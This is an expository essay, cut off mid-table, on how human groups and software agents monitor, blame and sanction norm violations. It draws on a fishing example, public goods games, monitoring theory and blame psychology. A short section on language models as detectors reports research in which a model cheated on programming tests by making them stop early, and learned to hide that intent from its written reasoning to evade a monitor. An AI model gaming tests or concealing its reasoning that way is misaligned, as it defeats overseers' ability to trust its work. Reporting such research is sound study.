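# How agents enforce norms on one another: monitoring, blame, sanction and reputation

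## Norms, deviation and social control

Members of a group often hold one another to shared rules without a central authority. They notice when someone breaks a rule, judge what that person did, and respond with a remark, a fine, a refusal to cooperate or a story told to the neighbours. Sociologists have studied this process as "social control" since about 1900. Economists reproduce it in laboratory games played for money. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have tried to build it into populations of software agents, which face the same problem as people when no single owner controls them all.

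In a simple example, five fishers share a lake and have agreed to take no more than ten fish each a day, so that enough are left to breed and all five do better over the years. One day four of them take ten and the fifth takes sixteen. No warden patrols the lake and no court will hear a complaint, so any response has to come from the other four, who may not even have noticed.

All five fishers are cognitive agents, which are human or artificial agents whose beliefs and goals govern their actions. The fifth fisher, for example, believed that more fish were within reach and had some use for them. The limit of ten is a norm, which is a formal or informal prescription that group members expect one another to follow. By taking sixteen fish, the fifth fisher violated the norm, or "deviated" in sociological terms. A catch of ten or fewer conforms to it, at least outwardly.

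### Prescriptions and regularities

In everyday English, "norm" can also mean whatever most people do, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Williams and Gibbs, in their encyclopedia entry *Norms*, use the word for a shared standard for judging conduct, which has nothing to do with averages. The word comes from the Latin for a carpenter's square, which shows whether a joint is true even in a workshop full of crooked joints. People can also behave alike without a norm, as when they all run from a fire because each of them has seen it. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, draw a similar distinction by imagining an individual alone in an environment. That individual will settle into patterns, since some actions help and others hurt, but these patterns are habits rather than norms, because norms regulate dealings between individuals.

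Conte and Dignum (2001), in *From Social Monitoring to Normative Influence*, describe the opposite case, a prescription without the regularity. Drivers know that they have to fasten their seat belts even where many of them, perhaps most, do not. If a norm were only a group's standard behaviour, a newcomer could fit in only by copying that behaviour, and could not learn any norm that the group mostly breaks. Suppose that four of the five fishers started taking sixteen. On the statistical reading, sixteen would now be the norm and the one who still stopped at ten would be the deviant. The other four would be the violators on the prescriptive reading, and the fifth would have grounds for complaint.

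The word "expect" has some of the same ambiguity. The other four may expect the fifth fisher to take sixteen tomorrow, meaning that they predict it, and still expect a catch of ten, meaning that they hold the fifth fisher to it. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, treats the expectation that goes with a norm as both a prediction and a prescription, which is why an agent who sees somebody break a norm feels disappointment and not just surprise. Williams and Gibbs note, however, that members of a group may foresee that others will drink alcohol without having a definite view on whether they should. They also discuss laws in a country under military occupation. If a norm requires wide agreement about how people ought to act, such laws are not norms, even though they are enforced. A definition based on mutual expectation also fits this case badly,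 since the occupier expects obedience and the neighbours may not. This problem matters little for enforcement among equals, because neighbours will not help enforce a rule that they do not expect one another to follow.

In *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013) describe two largely separate schools of research on norms. One studies regularities that emerge from behaviour, and the other studies obligations that institutions issue deliberately. The paper proposes that social and legal norms are both commands that agents recognise, represent and reason about, but that they differ in origin, transmission and enforcement. The fifth fisher would face the same kind of decision under the fishers' limit as under a government quota for the lake. But the limit arose among the fishers and passes by word of mouth, and its enforcement depends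 on how the others choose to respond to a breach, which is hard to predict. A quota would come from a legislature, in writing, with a fixed penalty.

Cecconi and colleagues programmed agents that infer which norms exist from what they see and hear. In their design, called EMIL-A, an agent forms only a candidate belief when it receives a message containing "must" or "must not", or a judgement such as that it is impolite not to answer when asked. The agent then observes how others behave. If the share who act accordingly passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief. If no further evidence arrives within a fixed time, the agent drops the candidate.

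This fits poorly with the seat belt example. An EMIL-A agent with a high threshold, among drivers who mostly ignore their seat belts, would hear the rule but never come to believe in it. The two accounts could be reconciled if the agent had a low threshold or had learned the rule elsewhere. They still differ on how much obedience a norm needs before it counts as being in force.

### Obeying and merely conforming

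A person can conform to a norm without obeying it. In Castelfranchi's example, a pregnant woman on a bus believes that she has a right to another passenger's seat. If he gets up because he has reached his stop, because he pities her, or because she offered him two dollars, she gets the seat, but he has not acknowledged her right. Similarly, a fisher on the lake whose net tears after the seventh fish stays within the ten-fish limit by accident, while one who could take more but stops at ten because of the limit obeys it. Both look compliant from the shore, but their behaviour will differ once the first fisher mends the net.

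On Castelfranchi's account, an agent obeys a norm by adopting a goal. He argues that an agent who adopts a norm acquires goals it never had before, and he objects that much writing on norms treats them only as removing options from an agent that already knows what it wants. Unlike desires, duties come from outside the agent, who need not understand what they are for. His example is a child who brushes his teeth every evening because his mother insists, without knowing about tooth decay. A fisher can likewise stop at ten without understanding fish stocks.

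Only an agent able to break a norm can obey one. If an agent's design makes the forbidden act impossible, its good behaviour is a result of that design rather than obedience. Castelfranchi sets a stricter ideal, in which the agent obeys because it recognises the norm and the authority behind it, and obedience from fear of a penalty is second best. Experimenters can rarely tell these motives apart, because they measure behaviour, such as the number of fish an agent catches. The distinction still matters in practice, because agents that obey for the norm's sake need less monitoring.

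An agent that adopts a norm also comes to want others to follow it. The limit applies to anyone who fishes the lake, so a fisher who adopts it as a goal now has a goal for the other four as well. Castelfranchi uses this to explain why agents subject to a norm monitor one another and repeat the norm as though they had issued it themselves. He adds a less noble motive, which is that people who give something up to keep a norm want others to do the same.

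### Two definitions of social control

The term "social control" once covered far more than it does now. The American sociologist Edward Ross popularized it with his 1901 book of that title. He defined it as intended domination that fulfils a function in the life of society, but Pitts and Etzioni complain in *Social Control* that he then included public opinion, law, education, custom, religion, ceremony and art, which left out very little of sociology. By their account, Talcott Parsons in 1951 and Richard LaPiere in 1954 narrowed the term to the control of deviance. Parsons saw people's dealings with one another as a system in balance. When deviance disturbs the balance, either the system changes or counteracting forces restore the balance, and these forces are the mechanisms of social control. *The Human Group* (Homans 1998), first published in 1950, has a chapter on social control that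 uses a similar idea. When a member departs from a norm, the others' reactions lead that member's behaviour back toward it.

Under this older definition, social control begins only after somebody deviates. The four fishers exercise it only when they confront the fifth about the sixteen fish.

Castelfranchi widened the definition to include what agents do beforehand to prevent a violation and what they do afterwards to approve of good conduct. His 2013 paper lists restating and confirming a norm as parts of distributed social control, alongside monitoring and enforcing it. In this sense, a fisher exercises social control by rowing past the other boats at dusk so that everybody knows somebody is counting, or by thanking a neighbour for throwing back an eleventh fish. Castelfranchi attached two conditions. A norm has to exist, because otherwise anyone who puts pressure on the fifth fisher is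 only pursuing their own benefit. The agent subject to the norm also has to be able to deviate from it, since otherwise there is nothing to control.

The wider definition seems better. Suppose the prospect of a quarrel keeps everyone on a lake to the norm of ten. An observer who counted only reactions to violations would find no social control there, even though it had prevented every violation. The wider definition is somewhat vague, because if approval counts, much ordinary friendliness may count too, which would bring us back to Ross's definition. The two conditions reduce this vagueness by requiring that the approval concern a norm and that the other agent could have broken it. The action need not be deliberate, since behaviour can have the function of keeping others in line without anyone intending it.

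Conte and Dignum describe a sequence that begins with monitoring. An agent observes others either to learn which norms are in force among them, as a newcomer does, or to check whether they keep the norms it already knows. The observer then evaluates their conduct against the norm. The fifth fisher's sixteen is over the limit of ten, for example, but the fisher may not have known about the limit. Next, the observer may intervene by persuading, reproaching or rewarding the other agent, or by imposing a penalty to take revenge, deter violations or teach the norm. The sequence can stop at any point. An observer may see a violation and let it go, and one who finds violations everywhere may give up the norm instead of defending it.

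A norm need not bind the person who enforces it. Pedestrians monitor drivers, and Conte and Dignum remark that the same people often behave just as badly when they drive. But they limit enforcement to people who are subject to the authority behind the norm. An atheist has no standing to check whether a Catholic goes to church, but may hold that Catholic to the religious tolerance that both owe as members of one society. By the same reasoning, a villager who never fishes could object to the sixteen fish if the village backs the limit, though a tourist probably could not.

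### Barriers, markets and copying

Social control is one source of social order. Social order is any pattern in collective behaviour that is stable enough to persist, whether it emerges from the agents' own actions or someone arranges it. The pattern need not be good. Five fishers who each take sixteen every year have a social order until the fish run out.

Catches of ten could become the order on the lake without social control if the boats had room for only ten fish. Castelfranchi's second condition would then fail, because this physical barrier would leave nobody able to deviate. Andrighetto and colleagues place norms in social reality, the part of the world that, like money and ownership, exists only because people jointly accept it, and they point out that norms therefore do not physically constrain anybody. A locked gate and a "no entry" sign may keep out the same number of people,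 but only the sign lets a passer-by decide whether to obey. In software, a server that rejects an agent's eleventh request works like the gate, but agents can still break a rule among themselves against sending more than ten.

Or the price of fish may have dropped so far that an eleventh fish costs more to catch than it sells for. Every fisher then stops at ten out of self-interest, which produces a market equilibrium. This equilibrium can be very stable, but no one has prescribed ten, and a fisher who took sixteen would lose money without wronging anybody.

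Copying is the harder case, because many social scientists have held that norms spread through it. Conte and Dignum trace the idea from social psychology into evolutionary game theory and early work on software agents, where simulated agents adopt the most frequent, most successful or nearest behaviour. They accept that imitation happens but deny that it is sufficient. People may be copied without knowing it, whereas those who want a norm kept deliberately put pressure on others. Agents can also tell a demand based on a norm from one that is not, even when giving in to either would earn them the same approval, and a theory based on copying and reward does not explain that ability.

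These cases can be distinguished fairly well by how the other four respond to the sixteen fish. With small boats, the situation never arises. In the market, they don't mind. If they are copiers, they may start taking sixteen themselves. If there is a norm and they care about it, they object. Most real groups will show some mixture of these, and an observer who sees only five catches of ten cannot tell which mixture.

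### Why designed order is not enough

The natural way for an engineer to prevent forbidden behaviour is to build a system that makes it impossible. Castelfranchi argued that computer scientists relied too heavily on this approach, with its rigid rules, constraining infrastructure and security devices. He thought that open systems of autonomous agents also needed social control that the agents exercise over one another. A system is open when agents built by different people can enter and leave it, each pursuing its own goals. He considered the approaches complementary and wanted all of them used, and he expected decentralised control to be one of the most effective.

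There are good reasons to think that design leaves a gap. Conte and Dignum cite an example from earlier work on teamwork among agents, in which a team of helicopters has an adequate plan, but one of them misses a boundary point and accidentally flies into enemy territory, which wrecks the whole plan. The others don't notice, because their own parts of the plan are undisturbed and none of them is watching the rest. Savarimuthu, Purvis and colleagues give another reason in *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*. In virtual worlds such as Second Life, where an agent may have an enormous number of possible states and actions, a central authority that monitored every interaction might need too much computation. They propose norms that the agents generate from their own interactions.

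People can also make exceptions to a norm. Suppose the fifth fisher took six extra fish for a neighbour who was ill. The other four can take that into account, and may decide that the fisher did nothing wrong or that the limit needs amending. They could not make an exception if the limit were physical, such as a boat with room for only ten fish.

None of this proves that decentralised control works. Where one owner runs the whole system and the forbidden acts are few and easy to specify, a barrier takes fewer resources and does not depend on anyone's vigilance. Spreading the monitoring among the agents also shifts the effort onto them, and each would rather leave it to the others.

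### The public goods game

Economists study that temptation with the public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money that would benefit the group more if contributed. In a common version four players hold 20 tokens each. Each decides privately how many to put into a shared pot, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, contributors or not. A player's earnings are therefore

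20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

Each token put in the pot produces 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 tokens for the group, so the group gains from every contribution. The contributor gets back only 0.4 tokens, a loss of 0.6, whatever the others do. If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, the free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the contributors earn 24 each.

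| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

In every row but the last, a player who switches from contributing to free riding gains 12 tokens, and each of the other three loses 8. Contributors end up with fewer than the 20 tokens they started with if two or more of the four players free ride, so a cooperative player has reason to worry about what the others will do.

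The game is a simplified version of the lake. A token in the pot corresponds to a fish left in the water, and the free rider corresponds to the fisher with sixteen. The match is loose because fish breed, unlike tokens. More importantly, the fishers have agreed on a limit, while the rules of the game do not require players to contribute. Free riding therefore violates a norm only if the players expect contributions of one another in the stronger sense, and the experimenter has to infer that expectation from how they react.

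In the basic game, a contributor who is angry with a lone free rider can only stop contributing. This cuts the free rider's payoff from 44 tokens to 36, but it also cuts the payoff of each of the two remaining contributors from 24 to 16. The protester gains 12 tokens, which makes the protest hard to distinguish from greed. To cancel the advantage of free riding, a penalty would have to fall on the free rider alone and take away more than 12 tokens, and the basic game gives players no way to impose one.

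## Detecting a norm violation

A penalty can fall on the free rider alone only if somebody knows who the free rider is. In many laboratory games this is easy, because the computer shows each player what the others contributed. On the lake, the other four have to identify the free rider from what they can see of a distant boat. They may fail to notice that someone took sixteen fish, or they may accuse a neighbour who took ten.

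### Learning, checking and influencing

Each activity in Conte and Dignum's sequence, from learning norms to checking others and influencing them, requires different beliefs and goals.

A newcomer to the lake who does not know about the limit takes the other boats' catches as a guide. The social psychologist Leon Festinger explained such comparisons by a need for consistency among one's own beliefs. Conte and Dignum offer the more practical explanation that agents look to others when they are unsure how to behave. Watching lets a newcomer find out without being noticed as an outsider. The newcomer can also learn what happens to violators without being punished, for example by seeing the other four fishers refuse to speak to the fifth for catching sixteen fish.

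An observer checking for a violation compares other people's conduct with a standard it already holds. An observer that merely copies others will remove a mismatch by changing its own behaviour, so only one with its own standard has any reason to change what others do.

| Activity | What the agent has to believe | What it wants | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Others may be following norms it does not know | To find out which norms are in force | It forms a belief about a norm, or merely copies |
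| Checking | A norm exists, has a legitimate source and binds the agents it is watching | To know whether they keep it | It presses them to conform, lets the matter go, or drops the norm |
| Influencing | They keep the norm too little, and can tell a demand based on a norm from any other demand | That they accept the norm and apply it | They obey more often, or they resist |

In Conte and Dignum's account of how agents accept norms, an agent that checks whether others follow a norm must be subject to the authority behind it, but the norm need not apply to that agent. An agent first tests whether a legitimate authority issued the norm and acted within its competence. It separately tests whether the norm concerns the agent itself. Checking others requires only the test of authority. People who benefit from a norm, as pedestrians do from a speed limit, have a good motive to check that others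 follow it. A group may also delegate the checking of certain norms to one member.

Checking for violations can also lead an observer to give up the norm, because the violations are evidence about whether it is still in force. If one of five boats has a catch of sixteen, it looks like a violation, but if four do, it looks more like the limit has lapsed. Conte and Dignum suggested using computer simulations to study how beliefs about a norm's effectiveness interact with the pressure to obey it. Chance probably plays a part too. On a larger lake, a fisher who happened to row past the three worst offenders first could conclude that a limit had lapsed when most of the boats were keeping to it.

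### The steps from act to violation

To detect a violation, an observer has to recognise a norm, decide that it applies, observe an act, compare the act with the norm and check for exceptions. People do this in a moment and rarely notice the separate steps, but a programmer has to supply each one.

Cecconi and colleagues designed EMIL-A, a software agent that recognises norms. For each thing it sees or hears, it records who acted or spoke, which action was involved, the type of input, and who observed it. The input may be behaviour, a plain assertion ("When asked, Paul answers"), a request, a statement about what one must, must not or may do, or a judgement of right and wrong. Behaviour, assertions and requests can only help to confirm a candidate norm.

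This makes reproaches very informative. Suppose an EMIL-A agent watched five boats bring in ten fish each for a month. It would form no belief about a limit, because nobody had said "must" or passed judgement. If one fisher then took sixteen and somebody shouted that this was wrong, the agent would have a candidate norm, and seeing more catches of ten could turn the candidate into a belief.

Once EMIL-A believes in a norm, it tracks the norm's salience, or how active the norm seems to be in the group. A later version gives the cues for salience explicit weights. Hearing somebody invoke the norm raises its salience three times as much as seeing somebody comply with it, and an unpunished violation lowers its salience twice as much as an act of compliance raises it. The norm's salience will therefore gradually fall if others break it with impunity, which is one way to program how agents give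 up norms, a process Conte and Dignum describe.

Copying other agents is far simpler to program than recognising norms, but it may not be enough to produce stable behaviour. In *The Complex Loop of Norm Emergence*, Andrighetto and Cecconi (2010) compared simulated agents that could recognise norms with agents that only imitated. When the agents moved between social settings, the norm recognisers settled on a single stable behaviour and the imitators did not. This result comes from programs in a simple simulated world.

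Next, the observer has to decide whether the norm applies. In EMIL-A, a belief about a norm specifies a behaviour, a situation and a set of agents. If the situation or the agent doesn't match, there is no violation. For example, if the fishers agreed on a limit of ten fish for the breeding season only, a fisher who takes sixteen in another month doesn't violate the norm. An observer who learned the limit from a shout across the water may easily have missed that condition.

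Observing the act is hard because norms and observations are expressed in different terms. *Monitoring norms*, a survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, gives the example of video surveillance. A camera registers brief events, such as a person walking, stopping or moving abruptly. The people who installed it care about longer activities, such as a fight or an abandoned bag, which software has to infer from the brief events. Sources may also contradict each other, as when a city's buses and its road sensors report different traffic. Some norms cannot be verified in practice, because they refer to something that no monitor can observe or because checking them would take too much computation.

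Computer security offers two methods for the matching step. An intrusion detection system can search for signs of known attacks, or it can learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. With the second method, nobody needs to list every possible violation in advance. But it treats typical behavior as the norm, so if most agents break a rule, it will flag the few who follow it.

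A detector also has to account for exceptions to a norm. A driver who stops at a green light to let an ambulance through has done the right thing, but a detector that applies only the rule about green lights will wrongly report a violation. The six extra fish for a sick neighbour are a similar case. Such exceptions determine whether a violation took place, while the violator's intentions and excuses matter when assigning blame.

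### Monitors that see only part of what happens

Much early work on norms in software assumed a monitor that could observe every act of every agent. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, dropped this assumption and worked out what a limited monitor can establish. For example, a speed camera can measure a car's speed only while the car is in front of it, and even then it may not be able to detect whether the driver is wearing a seat belt.

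Their definitions start from a run, which is one complete history of the system, such as everything that all five boats do. A norm divides the possible runs into those that comply and those that violate. When a run r takes place, the monitor narrows the possibilities down to a set m(r), containing every run that might, as far as it can tell, be the actual one. A perfect monitor always has m(r) = {r}. For a monitor that can distinguish nothing, m(r) contains every possible run. There are then three verdicts:

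- violation, if every run in m(r) breaks the norm;
- compliance, if every run in m(r) keeps it;
- "indifference", meaning that the monitor cannot tell, if m(r) contains runs of both kinds.

A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it reports really occurred, and complete if it reports every violation that occurs. The paper shows that a monitor is sound as long as it never rules out what actually happened. The true run is then always in m(r), so if every run in m(r) is a violation, the true run is one too. Limited sight can therefore make a monitor miss violations, but not report false ones. False accusations come from monitors that register things that did not happen, as a noisy camera does, or from observers who accuse somebody without being able to tell whether a violation occurred.

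Several monitors can be complete together, detecting every violation, even when none of them can do so alone. Suppose the fishers agree that exactly one of two members, A and B, must stay ashore each day to guard the nets. One observer can see only whether A is ashore, and another only whether B is. Neither can tell alone whether the norm has been broken, because that depends on where both members are. If they pool what they see, they detect every violation. In general, n monitors that each answer one yes-or-no question can sort runs into at most 2ⁿ classes, so a few simple observers who share what they see can draw fine distinctions.

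Bulling and colleagues also work through a case in which two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two cars must not be on the stretch at once. One monitor checks only whether the right-hand car has got through by the time the left-hand car has. It detects the left-hand car going first but misses both cars going through at the same time. Three other monitors, each checking for one forbidden way for the left-hand car to enter, together detect every violation. Deciding whether a given set of monitors is good enough is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

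If the monitors are not good enough, a designer can look for more information. Where this is impossible or would take too many resources, Dastani and colleagues mention weakening the norm until the available monitors can catch every breach. For example, if people on shore can count crates but not fish, the fishers might replace a limit of ten fish with one of two crates, and accept that someone who packs crates tightly can bring in more fish. Monitoring also takes time and attention. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, challenges the common assumption that monitoring takes no resources or that monitors have unlimited resources for it.

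### One monitor or many

Kaminka and Tambe give the example of a helicopter that strayed into enemy territory without its teammates noticing. Their paper, *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000), studies teams of simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players and compares central with distributed monitoring. The monitoring is meant to detect disagreements, in which teammates who should be carrying out the same plan are carrying out different ones.

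A central monitor had to infer each agent's plan from its visible actions, and the same action often fits several plans. If the monitor assumed that the team agreed whenever the actions allowed it, it raised no false alarms but missed failures. If it assumed disagreement instead, it caught the failures but also raised false alarms. It also had to watch every member of the team. When the agents monitored one another, a much simpler method was both sound and complete, even though they watched only certain key teammates. Each agent had the advantage of knowing its own plan for certain and could compare the others' plans with it.

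This is good evidence for distributed monitoring within a team, but it only partly applies to the lake. Teammates want failures to be discovered, whereas the fifth fisher wants to avoid detection and may land the catch after dark. Dastani and colleagues also point out that when agents monitor each other, an agent's own goals may conflict with its task as a monitor, so that it monitors strategically. For example, a fisher who plans to take sixteen tomorrow has a reason to overlook someone else taking sixteen today.

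### False alarms when most people comply

The errors discussed so far are mostly violations that observers miss. Observers also sometimes see violations that did not happen, and how serious this problem is depends heavily on how common real violations are.

Suppose 5% of catches on a large lake exceed the legal limit. An observer at dusk recognises 90% of the catches that are too big, but also mistakes 10% of the legal ones for violations. Out of 1,000 catches, 50 are violations, and the observer reports 45 of them. The other 950 are legal, and the observer reports 95 of those. Of the 140 accusations, 45 are true, so an accused fisher has about a 32% chance of being guilty, even though the observer judges 90% of catches correctly.

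The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any report, the odds of guilt are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A report is nine times as likely if the fisher is guilty (90%) as if the fisher is innocent (10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 19. If a second observer with the same error rates independently reports the same catch, that multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 19, and the probability of guilt is 81%. If the second observer looks and sees nothing wrong, that divides the odds by nine, and the probability of guilt returns to 5%.

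| Share of catches over the limit | Probability of guilt after one report | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

The more closely a group follows its norm, the less likely an accusation is to be true. A community that has nearly eliminated violations will punish mostly innocent people if it keeps acting on single reports.

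Waiting for a second report helps, but it lowers the share of violations that the group can act on from 90% to 81%, because both observers have to catch the violation. The reports also have to be independent, and among neighbours they often aren't. If the second observer only repeats what the first one said, the probability of guilt stays at 32%, however many people repeat the story. Partial dependence also makes the second report much less informative. Two people looking into the same low sun, for example, will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second observer repeats half of the first one's false alarms, and still confirms 90% of the true reports, the probability of guilt after both reports is only 46%.

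### Contributions seen with error

Economists have introduced this kind of error into public goods games with peer punishment, in which players see what the others contributed and can then pay to take money away from another member of the group. The experimenters made the information about contributions unreliable.

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni found that players remained very willing to punish even when their information about contributions was inaccurate. Once the error was more than trivial, punishment failed to establish cooperation and left the groups worse off than they would have been without it.

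Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, used a simpler kind of error and a longer game of fifty rounds. Each player either contributed or did not, and each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing to the group as a failure to contribute. A failure to contribute never appeared as a contribution. When players had accurate information, stronger punishments led to higher earnings, even after subtracting the cost of punishing. With the error, an ordinary punishment option significantly reduced earnings, even over fifty rounds. A severe one left earnings roughly equal to those of groups that could not punish, because the gains from extra cooperation roughly offset the damage from punishment.

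When most players contribute, even a 10% error rate means that many apparent free riders are innocent. If 80% of players contribute, 20% of the records correctly show free riding and another 8% wrongly show it, so 29% of the apparent free riders are innocent. If 95% contribute, the figure rises to 66%. Players who are fined despite contributing may well see less reason to continue. The two experiments do not prove that this is what went wrong, but they do show that the benefits of peer punishment depend on fairly accurate information, which players automatically have in a game with perfect records.

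### Language models as detectors

The formal monitors described above need a norm written in logical notation and a list of observable facts. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can take both in ordinary English. They could in principle handle recognition, matching and exceptions together, because their training text contains much of what people know about exceptions.

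*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems Using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which three models read 80 short stories set in a household and were asked which of ten norms the characters had violated. The majority view of three human readers counted as the correct answer. GPT-4 showed promise, and the two smaller models did worse. Such a score measures agreement with three people, which is reasonable for household norms but leaves open what a model should answer when people disagree.

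In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests stop early so that they appeared to pass. The monitor caught about 60% of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions, and about 95% when it could also read the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting. A weaker agent could thus police a stronger one when it had access to the stronger one's reasoning. People don't have this access to one another, and neither do software agents in an open system, where the owner of one agent can't see inside another.

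That access may not last if the group acts on what it finds. When the researchers trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, too much of this training taught it to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while it went on cheating. AI models have improved a great deal since both tests, and detection rates have probably risen too. The base rate of cheating still matters, though. If one task in a thousand involves cheating, and a monitor catches 95% of it while wrongly flagging 1% of honest work, more than nine out of ten of its accusations will be false.

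## From violation to blame

Suppose the other four fishers are certain that the fifth landed sixteen fish. They still can't decide how to respond from the number alone. The fifth fisher may have miscounted while hauling nets in the rain, counted correctly and wanted the money, or counted correctly but taken the extra six to feed a starving neighbour. If the agreement made no exception for hunger, the fisher broke the norm by six fish in all three cases. Yet most people would tell the fisher who miscounted to be more careful, get angry at the one who wanted money, and ask whether the neighbour needs more food.

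The versions differ in how much the fisher is to blame. Blame is a judgement that an agent is at fault for a violation, given what the agent caused, knew, intended and could have avoided. The word also covers expressing that judgement. A typical case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) is a wronged person who responds with resentment and a verbal rebuke. But a fisher may also blame a neighbour privately and keep quiet for the sake of peace.

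### An ordered set of questions

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish blaming a person from judging that an act was wrong. People can insist that stealing is just wrong without giving any grounds. But blame can harm the person blamed, so others expect the blamer to have grounds for it, which Malle and his colleagues call "warrant". It would sound odd to say, "The fifth fisher deserves blame, but I can't say why."

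In their theory, the path model, an observer arrives at blame by answering questions in a particular order:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, do the agent's reasons justify it? If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

If a storm had killed the six fish, the fishers might be upset, but they would have nobody to blame and no reason to ask about intentions. Once they know that the fifth fisher caught the fish, what they need to find out next depends on whether the catch was deliberate. If it was, they consider the fisher's reasons. Wanting money does little to justify breaking the limit, while feeding a starving neighbour may justify it completely.

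A fisher who miscounts has no reasons for taking sixteen, so the others ask instead whether the fisher had an obligation to keep count and was capable of doing so. Capacity is partly mental, whether the fisher could have foreseen the mistake, and partly physical, whether the fisher could have done anything about it. A fisher who never bothers to count may deserve considerable blame for an unintended violation. Malle and colleagues cite a finding by Hamilton that people in higher positions have stronger obligations to prevent harm and receive more blame when it happens.

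People can skip questions whose answers they already know. Someone who hears of a school shooting doesn't stop to wonder whether it was intentional. People may also fill in an answer from what they believe about the agent, for example by assuming that a rival always means harm. The path model allows for these shortcuts, so it is compatible with quick judgements of blame.

### Evidence for the order

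Malle and colleagues summarise two kinds of experiment from their own laboratory. In one, participants read brief descriptions of violations and could ask for any information before deciding who or what was to blame. When they knew only that something bad had happened, they mostly asked what had caused it. When they knew an agent had caused it, they mostly asked whether the agent meant to, and when they knew it was intentional, they mostly asked why. When the event was unintentional, they often asked whether the agent could have prevented it, but they also asked about the background and other people's involvement. In the other kind, the experimenters offered particular pieces of information, and participants accepted the predicted piece fastest and most often, even when they had only two seconds to decide.

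The second kind of experiment measured how quickly people revised their judgements. Participants might read that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. Some then learned that he could have prevented it, which fits that assumption. Others learned his reason for doing it, which means he did it on purpose. Participants took longer to update their blame in the second case, as expected if they have to return to the question of intention and start again from there.

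This is fairly good evidence about the order in which people look for information when they have little of it and no stake in the answer, but weaker evidence about neighbours who have dealt with each other before. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replied that blame may be a two-way process that people go through repeatedly, so that a tentative judgement of blame can change their view of the cause. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, raised a case that is harder for the model to explain, in which observers blame the victim.

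### Blaming first and justifying afterwards

The main rival theory reverses the order. Alicke (2000) argued in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* that people who learn of a harmful event immediately form a favourable or unfavourable impression of those involved, and that an unfavourable impression biases their review of the evidence towards blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) call such theories "blame-early" and theories like their own "blame-late" in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*.

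In a 1992 experiment, Alicke had participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. Some read that he was hurrying to hide cocaine, and others that he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. Those who read about the cocaine judged him to be more of a cause of the accident, although his reason for hurrying had no obvious bearing on what caused it. By the same process, fishers who already disliked the fifth fisher might decide that "I miscounted" was a lie.

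Malle and colleagues reply that character can be evidence. A man hiding drugs may well drive faster and pay less attention than one hiding a present, and the experiment did not measure whether participants had made that inference. They also point to studies of a homeowner who shoots a man he finds going through his daughter's dresser. Participants blamed the homeowner less if the man turned out to be a burglar than if he was the daughter's boyfriend. But in versions with a comparison group that learned nothing about the victim, learning that he was the boyfriend generally did not raise blame significantly, while learning that he was a burglar lowered it. A desire to blame would have produced the opposite pattern.

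In four further studies, Monroe and Malle gave people new information after they had made an initial judgement. People who wanted to blame would be quicker to raise their blame than to lower it, but the participants did both about equally readily. Either side can cite another experiment, by Nadler. A bad character increased blame when each participant read about only one person, but the effect disappeared when participants compared a good and a bad person who had caused the same harm. Nadler thought that people noticed the bias and corrected it, while Malle and colleagues think that the comparison helped people see that character was irrelevant.

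The reply works well against the claim that people decide on blame and then ignore the evidence, but less well against the claim that they read ambiguous evidence according to whom they like. Drawing inferences from character and being biased by it can produce the same answers. Malle and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to vary a fact that bears on only one question. An agent's physical strength, for example, may be evidence about what the agent caused but not about motive. Alicke's theory would gain support if an unfavourable fact of this kind shifted people's answers to every question. Under either theory, people should blame a disliked fisher who miscounts more than a popular one, at least when the facts are unclear.

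### Intention and outcome

Blame also depends on luck. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two men who drive home drunk and lose control on an icy road. One hits a tree and the other hits a child. In Massachusetts at the time, the first could expect a $250 fine and the second faced at least two and a half years in prison, although they had behaved equally badly.

To find out which judgements luck affects, Cushman wrote stories that varied three facts independently. In one of them, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will burn it, and whether it gets burned. Separate groups of 160 people, recruited online, rated how wrong her behaviour was, how forbidden it was, how much blame she deserved or how much punishment she deserved. The table gives the share of the variation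 in average ratings that each fact explained.

| Judgement | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
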